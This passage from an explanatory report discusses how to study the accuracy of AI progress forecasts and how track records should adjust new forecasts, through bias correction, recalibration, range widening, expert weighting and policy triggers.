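| Same questions for several methods | 2022 tournament, with experts, superforecasters, the public and two simple rules | Only four of the 38 resolved questions were about AI test scores and the Olympiad |
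| Trend forecasts published before the results | Pimpale and colleagues' forecasts for January 2026 | Three tests, all of work by AI agents |
| Full distributions | Metaculus and Hypermind | Some of Hypermind's were too narrow by design |
| Outcomes that need little judgement | ForecastBench's questions from published data | Few are about AI |
| Repeated rounds | LEAP's monthly surveys, and AI Impacts' repeated task list | LEAP is too new to have long-range results |

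The cheapest step would be to add the missing parts to a panel that is already running, such as LEAP, which has more than 300 experts. Five subdomains with 265 questions each make 1,325 questions. If 20 experts answered each question, each member of a 300-person panel would answer about 88 over seven years, or roughly one a month. Gruetzemacher and colleagues warn that the supply of experts is small and that badly run surveys could discourage them from taking part again, but this load seems bearable. The trend formulas and AI systems could answer every question at little cost.

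Finding suitable experts would be harder than finding time for them. LEAP's panel includes economists and policy researchers, but a comparison of subdomains would need enough roboticists to forecast robotics and enough mathematicians to forecast mathematics. Judging would also take a lot of work. Auditing SWE-bench Verified took six or more engineers per problem, and a study of this size would rely on dozens of tests.

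A study could use old forecasts to test some long-range accuracy without waiting years for new ones to come due. Gruetzemacher and colleagues suggest obtaining the data behind Mullins's 2012 study and separating AI from the rest of computing, which her categories did not do. Judges could then apply the same rule to those forecasts and to the ones in the 2016 survey. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also ask whether accuracy over one or two years predicts accuracy over five or ten. A new study could begin to answer this by asking the same people for both short-range and long-range forecasts from the start, though ten-year forecasts made in 2027 could not be checked until 2037.

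## How should a track record change the next forecast?

People who need a forecast now can't wait seven years for a better study. They can use existing track records to shift a forecast in the opposite direction from past errors, widen its range, give some forecasters more weight, or choose questions that people can answer well. Any of these can make a forecast worse if the record is short or comes from a different kind of question.

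### Correcting for bias

Suppose experts give a median of ten years for a milestone in mathematics. In eight comparable past cases, the event came on average in half the forecast time, so the geometric mean of the waiting-time ratios is 0.5. A full correction would cut the forecast to five years. But eight cases are few, and an average this far from 1 probably exaggerates the experts' usual error. Statisticians therefore apply only part of the correction:

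Corrected wait = stated wait × *R*^*w*, where *w* = *n* / (*n* + *k*)

Here *R* is the average ratio, *n* is the number of past cases, and *k* is the number of cases that would justify half the full correction. If *k* is 8, then *w* is 0.5 and the corrected wait is 10 × 0.5^0.5, or 7.1 years. With more cases showing the same average, the corrected wait moves towards five years.

| Past cases | Share of correction applied | Corrected median |
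|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 10 years |
| 2 | 20% | 8.7 years |
| 8 | 50% | 7.1 years |
| 24 | 75% | 5.9 years |
| 72 | 90% | 5.4 years |

The choice of *k* matters as much as the number of cases. *k* is the variance of single events around their group's usual error, divided by the variance of the usual error between groups (both calculated on the logarithm of the ratio). A *k* of 8 is about right if single events typically scatter by a factor of 2.7 and usual errors by a factor of 1.4. If usual errors varied by a factor of 2, *k* would be about 2, and the same eight cases would justify a forecast of 5.7 years. Nobody has measured either variance well for AI, so *k* has to be chosen by judgement.

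The eight cases may also count as fewer than eight independent pieces of evidence. If one new model settled all of them and their errors have a correlation of 0.3, they count as about 2.6, and the corrected median is 8.4 years. The average must also include overdue milestones, or the experts will look more cautious than they were.

### Recalibrating probabilities

Yes-or-no forecasts need a different correction. If events that a forecaster calls 80% likely happen 65% of the time, her probabilities are too extreme and should move towards 50%. A common method, Platt scaling, works with the log odds of a probability, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), and fits two numbers to past results:

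Corrected log odds = *a* + *b* × stated log odds

A value of *b* below 1 moves every forecast towards 50%, and a value above 1 moves them away from it. The number *a* raises or lowers all of them.

The measured gains from recalibration are small, and they come from AI systems answering questions on many subjects. Metaculus recalibrated AI forecasts from two of its quarterly tournaments, which improved the Brier score by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions and 0.005 on multiple-choice ones. Recalibration improved another system's Brier score from 0.0999 to 0.0934 on 177 past Metaculus questions. This moved it from slightly worse than the human crowd, which scored 0.0952, to slightly better, but the crowd's forecasts had not been recalibrated.

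Records on AI questions are usually too short to estimate *b* precisely. Prieto analysed 23 yes-or-no questions from an earlier Metaculus series, which top forecasters and AI safety experts had answered. His estimate implies that they were too cautious and should have said 85% when they said 70%. But the 95% confidence interval for that corrected figure runs from 70% to 99.7%.

### Widening the range

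When experts forecast a date, the width of their range can matter as much as its midpoint. Suppose the experts in the ten-year example gave an 80% range of 5 to 20 years. If past events scattered by a factor of 2.7 around the usual error, that range is much too narrow. Around the corrected median of 7.1 years, it should run from about 2 to 26 years. The table assumes that the logarithm of the wait follows a bell curve.

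| Forecast | Median | Chance within 5 years | Chance of more than 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| As stated | 10 years | 10% | 10% |
| Shifted only | 7.1 years | 26% | 3% |
| Widened only | 10 years | 25% | 25% |
| Shifted and widened | 7.1 years | 37% | 16% |

Shifting the forecast without widening its range almost rules out a wait of more than 20 years, which is far more confidence than such a scattered record justifies.

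Forecasters of test scores have also set their ranges too narrow, especially at the upper end. In August 2023 Steinhardt checked forecasts made a year earlier against the Metaculus community's latest forecast. Metaculus gave a 15% chance that the best MATH score in 2024 would exceed the 95th percentile of the AI experts in the 2022 tournament, and a 30% chance that the best MMLU score would exceed theirs. Both figures should have been near 5% if the experts had been well calibrated. The figure for Steinhardt's own MATH forecast was 7%. In *AI forecasting two years in*, he attributes his better result mainly to practice at calibration, and says that most novices underestimate how wide a 95% interval needs to be.

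### Weighting forecasters by accuracy

Cooke and colleagues developed a well-known way to weight experts in the 1980s. Each expert gives ranges for "seed" questions whose answers the organisers already know or will soon find out. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) explains that the weights depend on two scores, one for calibration and one for informativeness, which rewards narrow ranges. Experts whose calibration score falls below a cut-off get no weight.

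In 45 studies on various subjects, Cooke's weights beat equal weights 44 times. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) gives two reasons to discount this result. The studies scored the weights with the same formula and on the same seed questions used to set them. The comparison therefore doesn't test whether the weights help on new questions, which is what a forecaster needs to know.

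Weights based on short tests are also unreliable. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation* cites an estimate by Bolger and Rowe that ten seed questions are too few to tell whether experts are calibrated, and that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgements. Few AI experts have answered even a tenth as many questions.

Weighting may still help remove bad forecasters. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) applied Cooke's method to groups of language models that answered questions in several subjects, a different task from forecasting. Simple averages did well when all the models were strong, and Cooke's weights had a clearer advantage when the group included unreliable ones. More seed questions made the weights for each subject steadier.

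*Exploring Metaculus's AI track record* provides the closest thing to a direct test of weighting forecasters by their track records on AI questions. The Metaculus Prediction, which uses this weighting, beat the plain crowd forecast only on yes-or-no questions. It also pushes probabilities away from 50%, so the comparison can't isolate the gain from weighting.

Weights based on forecasters' records across many subjects may not suit AI. The 2022 tournament's overall results would justify equal weights for experts and superforecasters, but the experts did better on its few AI questions. *Aggregating predictions from experts* (2019), a review of methods, lists the principle of indifference, which gives everyone equal weight when there is no evidence about past performance. It seems sensible to start with equal weights and move away from them slowly as the subdomain's record grows.

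### Will the bias last?

After Prieto found that Metaculus forecasters had underestimated benchmark progress, Peter Mühlbacher of Metaculus asked him how likely they were to do so again on a similar number of new questions, and how much of the finding might be a statistical artefact. Prieto was fairly confident that the forecasters had been biased, but said this didn't mean the bias would continue. AI progress might slow down, though he wouldn't bet on that, and forecasters might have learned to expect more. He thought they already had to some extent, and said he certainly had.

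Metaculus then opened a question on the average percentile at which future benchmark results would fall in its community's forecasts. Mühlbacher noted that if people overreacted to Prieto's post, the average could be below the 50th percentile, a sign of overestimation. It is unclear how the question resolved, so it can't settle the argument.

The original tournament's 32 resolved benchmark questions all closed between September 2020 and April 2021, before any results were due, but they covered three different dates.

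| Result due | Questions | Lead time | Average percentile of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | 11 | 4–9 months | 77 |
| January 2022 | 10 | 11–12 months | 65 |
| February 2023 | 11 | About 22 months | 47 |

Forecasters underestimated progress most in their short-range forecasts and not at all in their long-range ones. They made all the forecasts before seeing any results, so they can't have learned from their early errors. They probably expected too little change over a few months and about the right amount over two years. On SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension test, the best score was 90.94% on all three forecast dates. That score fell at the 88th percentile of the forecast for the first date, the 35th for the second and the 11th for the third.

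Applying a correction learned from the June 2021 results to the 2023 forecasts would therefore have made them worse on average. The pattern is not certain, because the 32 questions cover only 13 tests. Two results for a video game also fell at the bottom of the range forecasters could choose from. Without those two results, the averages are 77, 73 and 52.

Anyone who consulted the track record in July 2021 might have corrected their next forecast in the wrong direction. An analysis from that month, which Prieto cites, covered 64 resolved AI questions and found weak evidence that forecasters had expected faster progress than occurred. The Hypermind contest began a month later. Its forecast for MATH turned out to be much too low, so lowering it would have increased the error.

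Forecasters may also have corrected themselves already. Steinhardt made his good forecasts for 2023 after underestimating progress on the MATH benchmark, so raising them to offset that error would have corrected for it twice. Organisers could reduce this risk by asking forecasters whether they have already adjusted for past errors, and by how much.

A correction based on one subdomain can also fail in another. The 2016 survey's forecasts for text were too cautious, but its four-year forecast for Angry Birds was too optimistic. Halving the Angry Birds forecast to correct for the error in text would have made it less accurate.

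A good forecasting record may not last. In *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 expert survey*, Levermore thought the respondents had done fairly well. But one reader concluded that they had probably been lucky, because experts in the 2022 survey still put several milestones about five years away that ChatGPT reached within months.

These cases support correcting a forecast only when the track record comes from the same kind of forecaster, in the same subdomain and at a similar lead time. LEAP's experts may soon have such a record. They have underestimated progress in both competitive programming and METR's task time horizon, but two cases would justify only a small correction. Applying the same correction to the AI Digest's respondents, who overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified in 2025, would be much harder to defend.

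### Do good short-run forecasters know more about the long run?

The Forecasting Research Institute compared the 2022 tournament participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions with their views on risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant, so accuracy on these short-term questions gave little indication of whose long-term forecasts to trust.

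The more accurate participants were therefore not consistently more optimistic or pessimistic about the long term. Nobody yet knows which view is right, so this doesn't show that accuracy is useless for long-range forecasting. The scores were also noisy, which would make any real relationship between accuracy and long-term views look weaker.

Even perfect forecasts of test scores might not tell us when human-level AI will arrive. Respondents to the 2025 AI Digest survey were about right on most of the tests, and their median date for machines better than people at every cognitive task was 2030. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* links their accuracy to that date, but calls the inference naive. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* points out that people can expect the same scores and disagree about what they mean, which is a good reason for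 caution. It calls this a crucial difference between Eli Lifland, a co-author of AI 2027 who expected human-level AI around 2031, and Ege Erdil of the company Mechanize, who has argued that it is several decades away.

The tournament's next questions resolve in 2030 and will test the forecasts over about eight years. One asks whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does, the experts will outscore the superforecasters on that question by 3.2 bits, using a log score. If he doesn't, the superforecasters will outscore the experts by only 0.12 bits, which would be very weak evidence about which group to trust.

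### What to do when the record is poor

Sometimes the best response to a poor record is to ask a different question. A hospital could ask how many scans each of its radiologists will read in two years. It needs that number for planning and probably already records it, whereas a forecast of when AI will replace radiologists would help it little. Epoch AI recommends collecting more data on AI's effects in the world, partly to give forecasters trends to extend. People may end up asking only about what is easy to count, so they should choose questions whose answers could change a plan.

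Where no better question exists, decision-makers can prepare for a range of dates. Suppose a regulator needs three years to write and introduce new rules before the mathematics milestone arrives. Under the experts' original forecast, the milestone has about a 1% chance of arriving within three years, so waiting looks safe. Under the shifted and widened forecast, the chance is 20%. Even without knowing which forecast is right, the regulator should probably start early drafting now, as long as it is cheap.

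More expensive steps can wait for a trigger, an agreed sign that sets off a prepared response. OpenAI's 2023 safety framework contains possible triggers. For example, a model could reach the "high" level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk by giving people with basic training, such as an introductory biology course, meaningfully better help in creating a threat. OpenAI raised the risk to that level in 2025, which the median respondent to the AI Digest survey had thought unlikely. A government that had tied extra safeguards to that level would have acted despite the poor forecast.

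A trigger needs a reliable measurement behind it. OpenAI itself decided when a model had reached each level, and it removed the persuasion category before the year ended. A company may also hesitate to publish a result that will bring stricter rules, as many respondents expected with Cybench. Governments would do better to use several tests and have someone independent run them.

Triggers also need to come early enough to leave time to act before the event. The best score on MATH went from about 7% to 50% in a single release, so a trigger set at 30% would have given no warning. Preparations that take years have to begin before the trigger, while forecasts still differ.
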